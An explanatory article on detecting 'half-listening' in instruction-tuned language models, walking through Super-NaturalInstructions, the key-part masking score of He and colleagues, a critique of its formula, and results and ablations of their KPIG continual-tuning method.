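# Do instruction-tuned language models use the key words of an instruction? Masking tests and what they show

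## Instruction tuning and the problem of half-listening

Instruction tuning trains a language model further on written instructions paired with good responses, so that a model that only continued text learns to answer questions, sort documents or write summaries on request. A tuned model can score well on the instructions from its training even if the words that set the task have little effect on its answers. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) called this half-listening in *Don't Half-listen*, which appeared at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They proposed detecting it by masking the key words of an instruction and measuring how the probability of the correct answer changes.

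### From the next token to a whole answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a stretch of text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. For a token $t$ with score $z_t$,

$$p(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. (Real vocabularies run to tens of thousands of tokens or more.)

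An answer usually has several tokens, and the probability of each one depends on the prompt and on the answer tokens before it. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer $y = t_1, \dots, t_K$ given the prompt $x$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(t_k \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}).$$

Suppose the right answer is "ASSISTANT", which the model's vocabulary splits into the tokens "ASSIST" and "ANT". If "ASSIST" has probability 0.6, and "ANT" has probability 0.98 when it follows "ASSIST", the whole answer has probability 0.588. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the first token. This is common because the first tokens of an answer tend to determine the rest, so He and colleagues give early tokens more weight in their score.

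A program can use these numbers to generate text by picking a token, appending it and running the model again. A researcher can also use them to score a given answer by appending it to the prompt and looking up the probability of each of its tokens, whether or not the model would have produced them. Scoring matters more here because it lets the researcher keep the answer fixed, change a few words of the instruction and see how far the answer's probability moves, even when the model's most likely answer stays the same.

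### What one training example contains

Instruction tuning uses the same probabilities as its target. For each training example, the procedure adjusts the model's parameters to lower the cross-entropy loss,

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(t_k \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1}),$$

which is small when the reference answer (the answer that the dataset counts as correct) has a high probability. The prompt $x$ enters this formula as one block of text. Nothing in the loss distinguishes a high probability that comes from the sentence stating the task from one that comes from the layout of the page.

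This matters more because the sentence stating the task hardly varies from example to example in the most widely studied training data. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is a public dataset of 1,616 language tasks of 76 types, including classification, extraction and rewriting. Eighty-eight contributors supplied the tasks and their instructions. Each instruction has a task definition, which states in plain language how to get from an input to an output, and usually a few worked examples of correct outputs (positive examples) and wrong ones (negative examples).

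One of the tasks, published as *task925 coached conv pref classifier*, shows how the pieces fit together. Its inputs are conversations about films between a user and an assistant, each followed by one further line of dialogue. A full example has these parts:

| Part | Content in this task |
|---|---|
| Task definition | Decide whether "USER" or "ASSISTANT" wrote the last line |
| Positive examples | Two conversations with the right label |
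| Negative examples | Two conversations with the wrong label |
| Input | A new conversation and the line to classify |
| Reference answer | "USER" or "ASSISTANT" |

In one instance, the conversation has turned to the film *Eight Crazy Nights*, the last line asks what it is about, and the reference answer is "ASSISTANT". The conversation and last line change in the next instance, but the definition and all four worked examples stay exactly the same, row after row.

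### One instruction, thousands of instances

The average task in Super-NaturalInstructions has 3,106 instances and a single instruction. This is the imbalance that He and colleagues, who used 128 of the tasks in their experiments, describe when they note that each task has hundreds to thousands of instances but only one handwritten instruction.

In the first seven rows of the published film conversation task, every line that ends in a question mark has the label "ASSISTANT" and every other line has the label "USER". The two positive examples fit the same rule. The rule presumably has exceptions, since users ask questions too, but a model that learned it would get most of the task right without using the definition. Because the definition is identical in every row, it could not help a model tell one row from another, and within this task the correct label depends only on the input.

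The definition does vary between tasks, and a model training on many tasks at once can use any distinctive feature to tell them apart. Every input in the film task contains an unusual tag, "classify_text", so even the input may be enough to identify the task. The wording of an instruction can also act as a label. A model can learn to connect a familiar opening sentence with a familiar set of answers, regardless of what the sentence means. A surface pattern is a feature of wording or format that goes with certain answers in training without stating the task.

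Models may not in fact learn this way, and Wang and colleagues' own results are partial evidence against it. They split their English tasks into 757 seen tasks for training and 119 held-out tasks for testing, and dropped any training task that shared a source dataset with a test task. They then trained versions of a three-billion-parameter model on different parts of the instruction, and scored each version on the held-out tasks with ROUGE-L, which measures how much the output overlaps with the reference answer. The score was 21.2 with only a short identifier in place of the instruction (the dataset's name and the type of task), and 45.0 with the task definition. So the definition does help the model on tasks it wasn't trained on.

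What it carries over is less clear. The definition in the film task, for example, contains the two permitted labels, and a model that just guesses between them will do far better than one with no information about the form of the answer. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, found that much of the gain from instruction tuning can come from such surface patterns, especially the output format. Worked examples can also replace the definition. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a model trained and tested with two positive examples and no definition scored 49.3, higher than the model with only the definition. With both, the score was 54.3.

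More training examples per task do not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues found that scores on held-out tasks stopped improving at about 64 examples per task, and they warned that using more risks overfitting to the training tasks. Scores kept rising when they added more tasks, each with a new instruction. Later experiments separated the effect of more instructions from the effect of more examples more cleanly. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) used artificial symbolic tasks and found that, for a fixed amount of data, more varied instructions helped more than extra examples of each one. The same held when the researchers fine-tuned pretrained models. *Only-IF* (2024) fixed the total at a million examples and varied the number of distinct instructions. Models trained on fewer than 300 instructions failed on new ones however many examples each had, while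 models trained on more than 1,000 succeeded even with very few examples of each.

Those thresholds are specific to that experiment's tasks and shouldn't be applied directly to English instructions, but they fit the argument about constant definitions well. If a model sees few instructions, memorising what each one calls for is an easy way to lower the loss. With a thousand or more, working out the answer from the wording becomes the easier way. He and colleagues trained on 88 seen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, with roughly 580 instances each, so their training instructions were highly repetitive.

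### What half-listening means

He and colleagues assume that some words in an instruction matter more than others. They call a run of consecutive words a key part if it determines the content, length or format of the right answer. In the film task, the words naming the two permitted labels are a key part. A remark that the model will be given a list of conversations is general description. Half-listening means answering from the familiar surface features of an instruction without using its key parts.

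The researchers' opening example comes from an in-house Chinese dataset. One task asks the model to assign merchants to categories, and another asks it to assign items to categories. The two instructions look alike, but each has its own list of permitted categories. The researchers trained the model on the merchant task and held out the item task. They tested it on the item task before and after this training, and the share of answers with categories that the item instruction does not allow rose from 36.4% to 49.6%. They attribute the rise to merchant categories appearing in answers about items.

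The model answered an instruction about items with merchant categories, even though the prompt listed the permitted item categories. This suggests that it responded to the wording the two instructions share and gave the answers that had gone with that wording in training. A model that had only become worse at sorting items would put them in the wrong permitted category or produce nonsense.

The example is suggestive but not conclusive, though. It covers only one pair of tasks, and they are unusually easy to confuse. More than a third of the answers already broke the rule before the merchant training began, so that training can account for only the further 13 percentage points. A model might also make some use of the list while a strong habit from recent training has more influence on its answer, which is a milder fault than ignoring the list. Telling these cases apart requires measuring how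 much the key parts contribute, which a count of wrong answers does not do.

Accuracy on the merchant task would not have revealed the problem. Suppose two models have finished training on it. One uses the list of categories in the instruction to choose its answer. The other has learned that prompts that look roughly like this one call for one of these particular categories, and it would give the same answers if the list were deleted. Both would get full marks on new merchants, because the key parts of the instruction are the same as in training, so remembering them leads to the same answer as using them.

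Held-out tasks are a better test because remembered answers may no longer fit, but both low and high scores are hard to interpret. A model can fail a held-out task because it lacks the knowledge, as a general-purpose model might with a delivery company's product categories. It can also succeed without much help from the definition if the prompt contains worked examples to imitate, and He and colleagues included two whenever they tested held-out tasks. Testing whether the key parts matter requires changing or removing them and comparing the results on the same input.

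### Why the term comes from continual training

The merchant example has a before and an after because He and colleagues were studying continual instruction tuning, in which a model trains on one task or group of tasks after another. This is practical for companies because new tasks arrive over time and retraining on everything collected so far is expensive. The researchers tried two arrangements on Super-NaturalInstructions. In the harder one, the model trained on the 88 seen tasks one at a time, and in the easier one, it trained on them a category at a time, in 34 steps.

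The well-known danger of such a sequence is catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it undergoes new training. *Self-Evolving LLMs via Continual Instruction Tuning* (2025) explains that parameter updates for a new task disturb or overwrite the internal representations that older tasks depend on. The problem is much older than current language models. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work on it from 1989, along with recent studies in which continual instruction tuning damaged reasoning, reading comprehension and instruction following itself.

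How much a model forgets depends heavily on how it is trained. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) examined instruction tuning in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 model families and found only low to moderate forgetting with current practice. Those models were instruction-tuned as one stage of a developer's pipeline, which is gentler than training on 88 narrow tasks in a row.

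Forgetting and half-listening are different faults, though they can occur together. Forgetting lowers a model's score on an old task. A common remedy is replay, which mixes a small sample of old training data into the new, and it can restore that score. He and colleagues object that replay may do this by refreshing surface patterns. The model sees the old instructions with their old answers again, so it may answer those correctly and still fail on a slightly different instruction.

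Half-listening can also occur when a model learns its tasks shuffled together rather than in sequence, since the argument from constant definitions does not depend on the order of training. He and colleagues trained a model on all the seen tasks at once, as in ordinary multi-task training, and then changed the labels that one familiar instruction asked for. The model kept giving the labels from its training.

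## How the masking test turns an instruction into a score

The masking test compares two runs of the same model on the same example. In one run, He and colleagues give the model the ordinary prompt and record the probability of each token of the reference answer. In the other, they replace the key parts of the instruction with the text [MASK] and record the probabilities of the same tokens. The score is the weighted difference between the two sets of probabilities.

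Each example consists of an instruction $i$, an optional context $c$ (such as a conversation to classify) and a reference answer $y$. Masking changes only $i$, so any change in the probability of $y$ comes from the change to the instruction. But masking inserts an odd symbol as well as removing some words, and either could affect the probability.

### How GPT-4 chooses the key parts

The score depends on which words are masked, and He and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, choose them. In their prompt, they define a key part much as the paper does and provide an instruction with an input and its correct output. GPT-4 returns a list of the key parts.

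Seeing the answer should help GPT-4 pick out the words relevant to it, but the list may depend on which example accompanies the instruction. Suppose an instruction for comparing two sentences has a rule for ties. If the example has no tie, GPT-4 may not list that rule. If the rule then stays in the masked version, the score can't measure whether the tested model uses it.

GPT-4 lists the words that should matter for the task, and the test checks whether the answers of the tested model, usually a different one, depend on them. This suits the purpose of finding important words that the tested model ignores, because a list of the words it relies on would leave those out.

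### One instruction before and after masking

One of the 88 seen tasks, much like the film conversation task, asks whether a "User" or an "Agent" spoke a line of dialogue. The lines come from SMCalFlow, a collection of English conversations about calendar events, weather, places and people, introduced in *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (2020). He and colleagues print six versions of the instruction, each with GPT-4's list of key parts. The table shows the fifth version sentence by sentence, partly paraphrased, with one [MASK] for each key part.

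| Sentence in the instruction | Key part | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| The model will see a fragment of a conversation between a User and an Agent | None | Unchanged |
| "Your responsibility is to identify the speaker" | "identify the speaker" | "Your responsibility is to [MASK]" |
| The User typically tells the Agent to organise events, look up their details and check the schedule | Everything after "The" | "The [MASK]" |
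| Conversely, the Agent's reply responds to the User or asks a further question | Everything after "Conversely, the" | "Conversely, the [MASK]" |
| "Respond with either 'User' or 'Agent'" | The whole sentence | "[MASK]" |

Masking the key parts removes 42 of this instruction's 68 words. The remaining 26 words don't state the task, describe the two speakers or list the permitted answers.

The opening sentence still mentions a User and an Agent, though. A capable model might guess from that sentence and the dialogue that it should name the speaker, and a model trained on this task would hardly need to guess. So the score measures only what the key parts add to the rest of the prompt, and they add less when the rest of the prompt repeats them.

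The six lists also show how much the score depends on which parts GPT-4 picks as key. In the first five, the key parts include the description of what Users and Agents typically say. The sixth version of the instruction has nearly the same description, but GPT-4 left it off the list. It instead listed a request to support the judgement with reasonable analysis, which has little to do with whether the answer is "User" or "Agent". Masking the sixth version therefore leaves the description in place, so the performance of a model that relies on it would drop less than with the other five. That version could get a lower score because of GPT-4's list, even if the model uses the instruction in the same way.

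He and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully compare GPT-4's extraction with manual work for accuracy and controllability. They also suspect that GPT-4 has trouble extracting from the instructions for generation tasks, such as writing a title, because those instructions contain fewer definitions and constraints.

A human check would have been feasible. In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) sorted the text of the task definitions in Super-NaturalInstructions by hand into eight types of content, including the action to perform, the list of labels and the meaning of each label. Three annotators worked on the same 150 definitions and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). Under this scheme, the key parts in the table would count as an action, two label definitions and a label list, and the unmasked opening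 sentence as a description of the input.

But sorting text by type is easier than deciding which words matter. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven datasets in which people marked the words that support the right answer. It reports agreement for six of these, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from about 0.62 to 0.85. People agree well on such judgements but far from perfectly, so even a careful human list of key parts would include some debatable choices. Checking against such a list would probably still have caught the missing description in the sixth version.

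### The formula

With $x$ for the instruction and context together, and $t_1, \dots, t_K$ for the tokens of the reference answer, He and colleagues define

$$\mathrm{Info}(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha^k \, p(t_k).$$

Here $p(t_k)$ is the probability of the $k$-th answer token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. The number $\alpha$ sets how fast the weights shrink. At $\alpha = 0.3$, the value for the experiments on Super-NaturalInstructions, the first three tokens have weights of 0.3, 0.09 and 0.027. The key-part information gain is then

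$$G = \mathrm{Info}(y \mid x) - \mathrm{Info}(y \mid \mathrm{mask}(x)).$$

Info is a sum with one term per token, so an improbable token affects only its own term. This makes Info less sensitive to a single improbable token than the probability of the whole answer, which is a product and falls to near zero if any token's probability is near zero.

The simplest case is an answer of one token. All the probabilities in this table are invented, and the scores use $\alpha = 0.3$.

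| Probability, full instruction | Probability, masked instruction | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.12 |
| 0.09 | 0.05 | 1.8 | 0.012 |
| 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.0057 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.56 | −0.12 |

In the first row, the probability falls by 0.4, and multiplying this by the weight of 0.3 gives a score of 0.12. In the second row, the probability falls by the same proportion, but the score is only a tenth as large because the formula uses the difference between the probabilities, not their ratio. In the third row, the key parts make the right answer twenty times as likely, but the score is close to zero because the answer is improbable with or without them.

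When models are compared, a low score can reflect weak ability at the task as well as poor use of the instruction. A model that is weak at a task gives the reference answer a low probability under any instruction, so its score will be small even if masking the key parts cuts that probability by a large proportion. A strong model starts with a higher probability, which can drop further.

### Why the name is misleading

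In information theory, information gain is calculated from logarithms of probabilities and measured in bits or a similar unit. The score from He and colleagues is a difference of weighted probabilities, with no logarithm, whereas a logarithmic score would treat the first two rows of the table as equal.

He and colleagues also describe the gain as how much the masked words reduce uncertainty. That is only loosely true, because the formula uses the probability of one answer and not how the remaining probability is spread over the others. Suppose a model gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 and the right one 0.01 with the masked instruction, and gives each 0.5 with the full instruction. The score is 0.147, a substantial gain at this setting, even though the model has gone from almost certain to completely undecided.

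### Why the first tokens count most

He and colleagues chose shrinking weights because later tokens in an answer tend to be more probable. By the middle of an answer, much of the solution is already in the model's context, whether or not the instruction has its key parts.

Take the answer "ASSISTANT" again, with "ASSIST" at 0.6 and "ANT" at 0.98 under the full instruction, and suppose that masking lowers them to 0.4 and 0.97. Then

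$$G = 0.3 \times (0.6 - 0.4) + 0.09 \times (0.98 - 0.97) = 0.06 + 0.0009 = 0.0609.$$

Nearly all of the gain comes from the first token.

The decay is useful in long answers, where small changes across dozens of late tokens could otherwise add up to more than the large change at the start. It isn't needed to cancel the predictable tokens, because a token that is equally probable in both runs adds nothing to the score at any weight.

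The drawback is that the score is barely sensitive to some of the constraints that He and colleagues count as key parts. One of their held-out tasks asks for a story title of at most three words. A model obeys this limit by stopping, and after a three-word title it can stop no earlier than the fourth token. The weight there is $0.3^4$, or 0.0081, so even a complete change in the probability of stopping would move the score by less than 0.01, assuming that the end-of-answer marker counts towards the score at all. The score is much more sensitive to a required format that appears at the start of the answer, such as an opening bracket or a capital letter.

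The first token usually determines a classification label, but it may determine very little of a title or summary. If a reference title begins with "The", the probability of "The" still gets the largest weight, even though a good title could begin with another word.

He and colleagues chose $\alpha$ by its effect on training, where they also use the score. They did not test which value best detects a model that uses only part of an instruction. They tried five values on Super-NaturalInstructions and compared the resulting models by P-score, a measure of task performance. On held-out tasks, the P-score ranged only from 41.4 to 42.5 for $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.6, and fell to 38.5 at 1.0, where all tokens have equal weight. Some decay clearly helped their training method, but these results don't show that 0.3 is the right value for measurement.

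### How high the score can go

A token's probability is at most 1 under the full instruction and at least 0 under the masked one. The largest possible gain is therefore the sum of the weights, $S_K = \alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots + \alpha^K$. Multiplying this sum by $\alpha$ and subtracting the result from $S_K$ cancels every term except the first of one and the last of the other:

$$S_K - \alpha S_K = \alpha - \alpha^{K+1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad S_K = \frac{\alpha(1 - \alpha^K)}{1 - \alpha}.$$

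When $\alpha$ is below 1, $\alpha^K$ shrinks towards zero as the answer gets longer, and the ceiling approaches $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$. He et al. used $\alpha = 0.3$ on Super-NaturalInstructions and $\alpha = 0.6$ on their in-house Chinese dataset, so the scores for the two datasets are on very different scales.

| Tokens in the answer | Ceiling at α = 0.3 | Ceiling at α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
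| 2 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 1.49 |
| No limit | 0.43 | 1.50 |

A score of 0.30 is the maximum for a one-token answer in the English experiments, but a fifth of the maximum for a long answer in the Chinese ones. Scores are therefore not comparable between the two datasets, or between answers of different lengths within one dataset. For example, if masking lowers the probability of every answer token by 0.4, then at $\alpha = 0.3$ a one-token answer scores 0.12 and a two-token answer scores 0.156.

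Dividing each score by its ceiling would put them all on a scale from −1 to 1, but scores at different values of $\alpha$ would still not be fully comparable, because they weight the parts of the answer differently. The first token of a long answer accounts for 70% of the ceiling at $\alpha = 0.3$ and only 40% at $\alpha = 0.6$.

The highest score possible in practice can be much lower. Suppose a task has two equally common one-token labels, and the masked prompt still leads the model to answer with one of them but doesn't indicate which. The right label then has an average probability of 0.5. Even if the full instruction raises this to 1, the average score is only 0.15. A higher average would mean that the right label's probability had fallen below 0.5 under the masked instruction, for instance because the model no longer gave either label reliably. A high score on such a task can therefore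 reflect information about which labels to use as much as information about how to choose between them.

### What positive, zero and negative scores mean

A positive score means that the reference answer is more probable with the key parts of the instruction than without them, and He and colleagues interpret a larger score as greater sensitivity to the task. When the two versions give similar results, the score is near zero, and they conclude that the model may be half-listening. They are right to say "may", because the score can also be near zero when the answer is improbable with either version or when the prompt repeats what the mask removed.

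A score is negative when the reference answer becomes more probable after masking. The paper does not interpret negative scores separately, and its training method treats them as the lowest scores.

The same kind of subtraction appeared earlier in ERASER, where DeYoung and colleagues called it comprehensiveness. They took the probability of a model's prediction on a full text and subtracted the probability of the same prediction after deleting the words that supposedly explained it. They read a high value as evidence that those words influenced the model and a low value as evidence against it. A negative value means the model became more confident without the words, which they called counterintuitive if the words were the reason for the prediction.

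DeYoung and colleagues' comprehensiveness score tracks the probability of the answer the model originally predicted, right or wrong, while He and colleagues' masking score tracks the reference answer. Suppose a model reads the descriptions of User and Agent but mixes them up. With the full instruction, it gives the wrong label a probability of 0.9 and the right one 0.1. With the masked instruction, it gives each 0.5. Masking therefore moves 0.4 of probability from the predicted label to the reference label, which makes comprehensiveness strongly positive and the masking score −0.12. The key parts had a large effect on this model, so the negative score here reflects misunderstanding rather than inattention.

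Averaging can hide such effects. He and colleagues average the score over a random sample of examples from each task, ten per task in the English experiments. Suppose a model gives both labels a probability of 0.5 under the full instruction but gives "User" 0.9 under the masked one. Each "User" example then scores −0.12 and each "Agent" example scores +0.12. With equal numbers of both, the average is zero, the same as for a model whose probabilities did not change.

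A positive score also needs a baseline, because removing almost any words from a prompt can disturb a model. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also calculated comprehensiveness for words ranked at random, averaging over several amounts of deletion. On movie reviews, random deletion lowered the probability by 0.058, nearly a third of the 0.187 drop from deleting the words ranked highest by the best of three ranking methods. On e-SNLI, a dataset of short sentence pairs, the drops were 0.081 and 0.437, so random deletion produced less than a fifth of the effect.

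He and colleagues report no comparable baseline for their masking score. Masking an equal number of other words would be hard for some instructions because they have too few. The User and Agent instruction, for example, has 42 words in its key parts and only 26 outside them.

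## A training experiment built on the masking score

A model's masking score might make no difference to how well it follows instructions. One way to check is to train a model in a way that should raise the score, then test whether it behaves better on tasks it never trained on. He and colleagues did this with a method they call KPIG, after key-part information gain. If the model improves on those tasks, the score probably measures something relevant to following instructions. But KPIG changes several parts of training at once, and some of them might help for reasons unrelated to masking.

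### Rewriting the instructions

The first change addresses the shortage of instructions. Before training, GPT-4 rewrites each task's instruction 30 times, making a pool of 31 versions with the original. Each rewrite starts from a random version in the pool and uses one of four strategies. Three make the instruction longer and more complex by making its concepts more specific, asking for reasoning or adding a constraint. The fourth rewords the general description and leaves the key parts nearly unchanged. GPT-4 then lists the key parts of the new version. During training, each example gets a version from the pool, so the same opening sentence no longer always appears with the same set of answers.

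The reference answers don't change, so GPT-4's prompt requires that the new instruction still lead from the example's input to its existing output. If a rewritten instruction adds a requirement that the old answer doesn't meet, training on that example teaches the model to ignore part of an instruction. One such requirement is the request for supporting analysis in the sixth User and Agent instruction, which He and colleagues kept for testing.

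### Choosing which old tasks to replay

KPIG trains on the tasks in sequence and mixes old examples into each new task. At each step on the English data, it uses the model from the previous step to compute the masking score for ten random examples of every earlier task. It then takes the ten examples from each of the ten tasks with the lowest average scores and adds these 100 old examples to the roughly 580 new ones.

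A low score can mean that a model is weak at a task rather than that it makes little use of the instruction. This matters little for replay, since the task needs more practice in either case. It is harder to justify the effect of answer length: tasks with short answers have a lower maximum score, so the rule replays them more often, other things being equal.

### A penalty on the masked instruction

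The training loss has two terms:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{JSD}}.$$

The first loss term is the ordinary cross-entropy on the full instruction. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, applies only to the masked instruction. It measures how much the predictions of the model in training differ from those of a frozen copy from the previous step.

The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$. With $R$ as their average,

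$$\mathrm{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{R(v)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_v Q(v)\log\frac{Q(v)}{R(v)}.$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and, with natural logarithms, at most about 0.69.

Suppose a model starts a new two-label task by giving the right label a probability of 0.5, with or without the key parts. Cross-entropy training raises this to 0.9 under the full instruction. Because the masked prompt looks much the same, the probability under it may also rise to 0.9, which would leave the masking score at zero. The frozen copy still gives 0.5 under the masked prompt, so the divergence between the two models there is about 0.10. If the penalty pulls the masked probability back to 0.5 while the full one stays at 0.9, the score becomes 0.12, and the model has had to learn the task in a way that depends on the key parts.

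The penalty is meant to discourage bad habits, but it also discourages some legitimate learning, such as getting better at recognising how assistants talk. That improves a model's predictions under the masked instruction too, especially if some hint of the task remains there. The penalty also does little to undo a surface pattern learned in an earlier step, because it keeps the masked predictions close to those of the frozen copy, which already has the pattern.

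The score enters training once more through a temperature, a number that divides the model's token scores before the softmax step. For a masking score of $G$, the temperature is

$$\beta = 2 - \min(G, 1).$$

A score of zero gives a temperature of 2, and a score of 1 or more gives a temperature of 1, which leaves the distribution unchanged. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution, so that at a temperature of 2, probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The model's predictions are therefore flattened most where the key parts add least. The effect varies little on the English data, because $G$ cannot exceed 0.43 and the temperature stays between 1.57 and 2. $G$ can go higher on the Chinese data, which allows the full range of temperatures.

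### Measuring performance and violations

He and colleagues report two scores for each model. The P-score measures task performance, and higher is better. Its metric depends on the task: accuracy for classification, for example, F1 for extracting names (which balances finding every name against adding wrong ones), or ROUGE for generated text. For some open-ended tasks, a GPT model judges the answers. The V-score measures how often answers violate explicit constraints in the instruction, and lower is better.

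Four student volunteers with computing backgrounds marked the constraints and chose the metrics. They looked for required formats such as JSON or a particular separator, limits on length, and lists of permitted answers. A task entered the dataset only if at least three of them agreed on it.

The V-score measures half-listening more directly than the P-score does, since a model can break a format rule even when it knows the subject well. But it covers only part of the problem. In more than half of the 40 held-out English tasks, the marked constraint is to choose from a set of options, and a model that picks permitted labels at random never violates it. About a quarter of the tasks, mostly text generation, have no marked constraint. The two worked examples in each held-out prompt can also show a model what form of answer is permitted.

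### The models, the tasks and the rival methods

The English experiments start from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023 and had already trained to follow instructions. They use 88 seen tasks and 40 held-out tasks, with 100 test examples per task. The Chinese experiments use a different seven-billion-parameter model and the researchers' in-house data, with 13 seen tasks, seven held-out tasks and 500 test examples per task. The researchers train each model for one pass through its training data.

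Many of the held-out English tasks closely resemble training tasks. For example, the model trains on spotting stereotypes about professions and is tested on spotting stereotypes about race. It also trains on identifying one strategy in a collection of negotiation dialogues and is tested on identifying another. This overlap, which Wang and colleagues had taken steps to avoid, makes the test a weaker check on generalisation to unfamiliar tasks. But it is quite useful for testing whether a model overlooks key words, because the model might repeat the answers it learned in training when a familiar-looking instruction requires something different.

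He and colleagues compared KPIG with the untuned chat model, training on all seen tasks at once, and ten methods for training in sequence or combining separately trained models. The simplest of the ten, sequential tuning, trains on one task after another with no protection against forgetting. Others penalise changes to important parameters, merge several models into one, or generate artificial examples of old tasks.

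The closest competing methods also replay old data but choose it differently. DynaInst selects examples by the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of how uncertain they are. *InsCL* (2024) bases the amount of replay from each old task on that task's similarity to the current one, and uses information about the instructions to favour high-quality examples.

### Results on held-out tasks

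The table gives the results of training on one task at a time. The untuned model and the model trained on all tasks at once are reference points, since neither learns the tasks in sequence.

| Model or method | English seen P | English held-out P | English held-out V | Chinese held-out P | Chinese held-out V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 43.2 | 43.8 | 1.5 | 39.1 | 13.5 |
| All seen tasks at once | 59.8 | 41.4 | 4.2 | 49.9 | 10.8 |
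| Replay by entropy | 50.9 | 38.7 | 4.4 | 44.6 | 10.9 |
| Replay by task similarity | 52.5 | 38.4 | 5.5 | Not reported | Not reported |
| KPIG | 52.2 | 42.5 | 1.7 | 47.8 | 3.3 |

Plain sequential tuning did far worse on the English held-out tasks, with a P-score of 25.9 and a V-score of 24.1. Training on 88 narrow tasks in a row badly damaged an ability the chat model started with, and KPIG prevented nearly all of that damage. KPIG also beat every other sequential method on held-out tasks on both scores.

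But on this dataset, KPIG preserved the English model's ability to follow new instructions without improving it. On held-out tasks, the untuned model scored slightly higher on performance and slightly lower on violations than the model trained with KPIG. Training one category at a time gave much the same result, with a P-score of 43.6 and a V-score of 1.2. The model gained nine points on the seen tasks and lost little elsewhere.

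The Chinese results are more relevant to whether models use the key words of an instruction. The untuned model broke many of the rules, and training it on all seen tasks together raised its performance by more than ten points but reduced violations only from 13.5 to 10.8. KPIG reduced them to 3.3, with a P-score about two points below that of the model trained on all seen tasks. KPIG therefore improved the Chinese model's ability to follow instructions for tasks outside its training much more than ordinary training on the same tasks did.

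This experiment is the best evidence that training a model to use the key words of an instruction can improve its behaviour. However, the evidence comes from seven tasks in a private dataset, and the researchers tested the separate parts of KPIG only on the English data. GPT-4's rewrites also add constraints to the training instructions, which could by itself teach a model to attend more to constraints.

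*InsCL* scored 0.3 points higher than KPIG on the English seen tasks. He and colleagues suggest that this is because it replayed more data, with a maximum of 200 examples. The extra replay made training slower. A full English run on eight graphics processors took 440 minutes with InsCL, compared with 340 for KPIG and 200 for plain sequential tuning.

### Removing one part at a time

An ablation removes a component and repeats the training to measure how much that component contributed. These are the English results, again with one task at a time.

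| Version | Seen P | Seen V | Held-out P | Held-out V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete KPIG | 52.2 | 3.5 | 42.5 | 1.7 |
| No rewritten instructions | 52.5 | 4.1 | 41.6 | 3.2 |
| No masking | 48.3 | 4.9 | 41.2 | 3.6 |
| No Jensen-Shannon penalty | 52.9 | 4.7 | 39.4 | 5.9 |
| No variable temperature | 51.7 | 4.4 | 40.9 | 4.0 |

Without masking, violations on held-out tasks roughly doubled, from 1.7 to 3.6, and performance on seen tasks fell by almost four points. He and colleagues take this as proof that masking helps the model learn what each task requires.

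The fall on seen tasks has a simpler explanation, though. The penalty in the version without masking compares the two models' predictions on the full instruction. On every new example, the cross-entropy term then pushes the model towards the reference answer while the penalty holds it near its old predictions for the same prompt. A model trained like this should learn new tasks less well whether or not half-listening is a problem. This version also replaces the replay rule with one based on entropy, so the comparison changes two things at once.

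Violations on held-out tasks doubled without masking, which is better evidence that masking helps. But removing the rewrites raised violations nearly as much, and removing the penalty or the temperature raised them more, so no single component accounts for the complete method's low figure. The reduced versions may also be at a disadvantage because the settings were tuned for the complete method.

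A more direct test would mask an equal number of words outside the key parts and keep everything else the same. If that version did as well, the benefit would come from making the model more stable on damaged prompts in general, but if it did worse, the choice of key words would matter. He and colleagues did not run this comparison.

### The cost of a stronger penalty

The researchers also varied $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty. A larger value helped held-out tasks and hurt seen ones.

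| λ | Seen P | Held-out P | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 54.7 | 37.1 | 45.90 |
| 0.01 | 52.6 | 40.8 | 46.70 |
| 0.02 | 52.2 | 42.5 | 47.35 |
| 0.05 | 49.6 | 43.3 | 46.45 |
| 0.1 | 47.6 | 44.0 | 45.80 |

At the largest value, the held-out score is almost the same as the untuned model's (43.8), and more than half of the improvement on seen tasks is lost. Many penalties for departing from an earlier model would produce this kind of trade-off, even if they didn't make the model more attentive to key words.

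The drop in performance on seen tasks also suggests that the penalty restrains some legitimate learning. If everything the model needed to learn depended on the key parts, it could fit the full instructions without changing its predictions on masked ones, and a larger $\lambda$ would barely reduce performance. But much of what a model learns about a task affects its predictions under both prompts.

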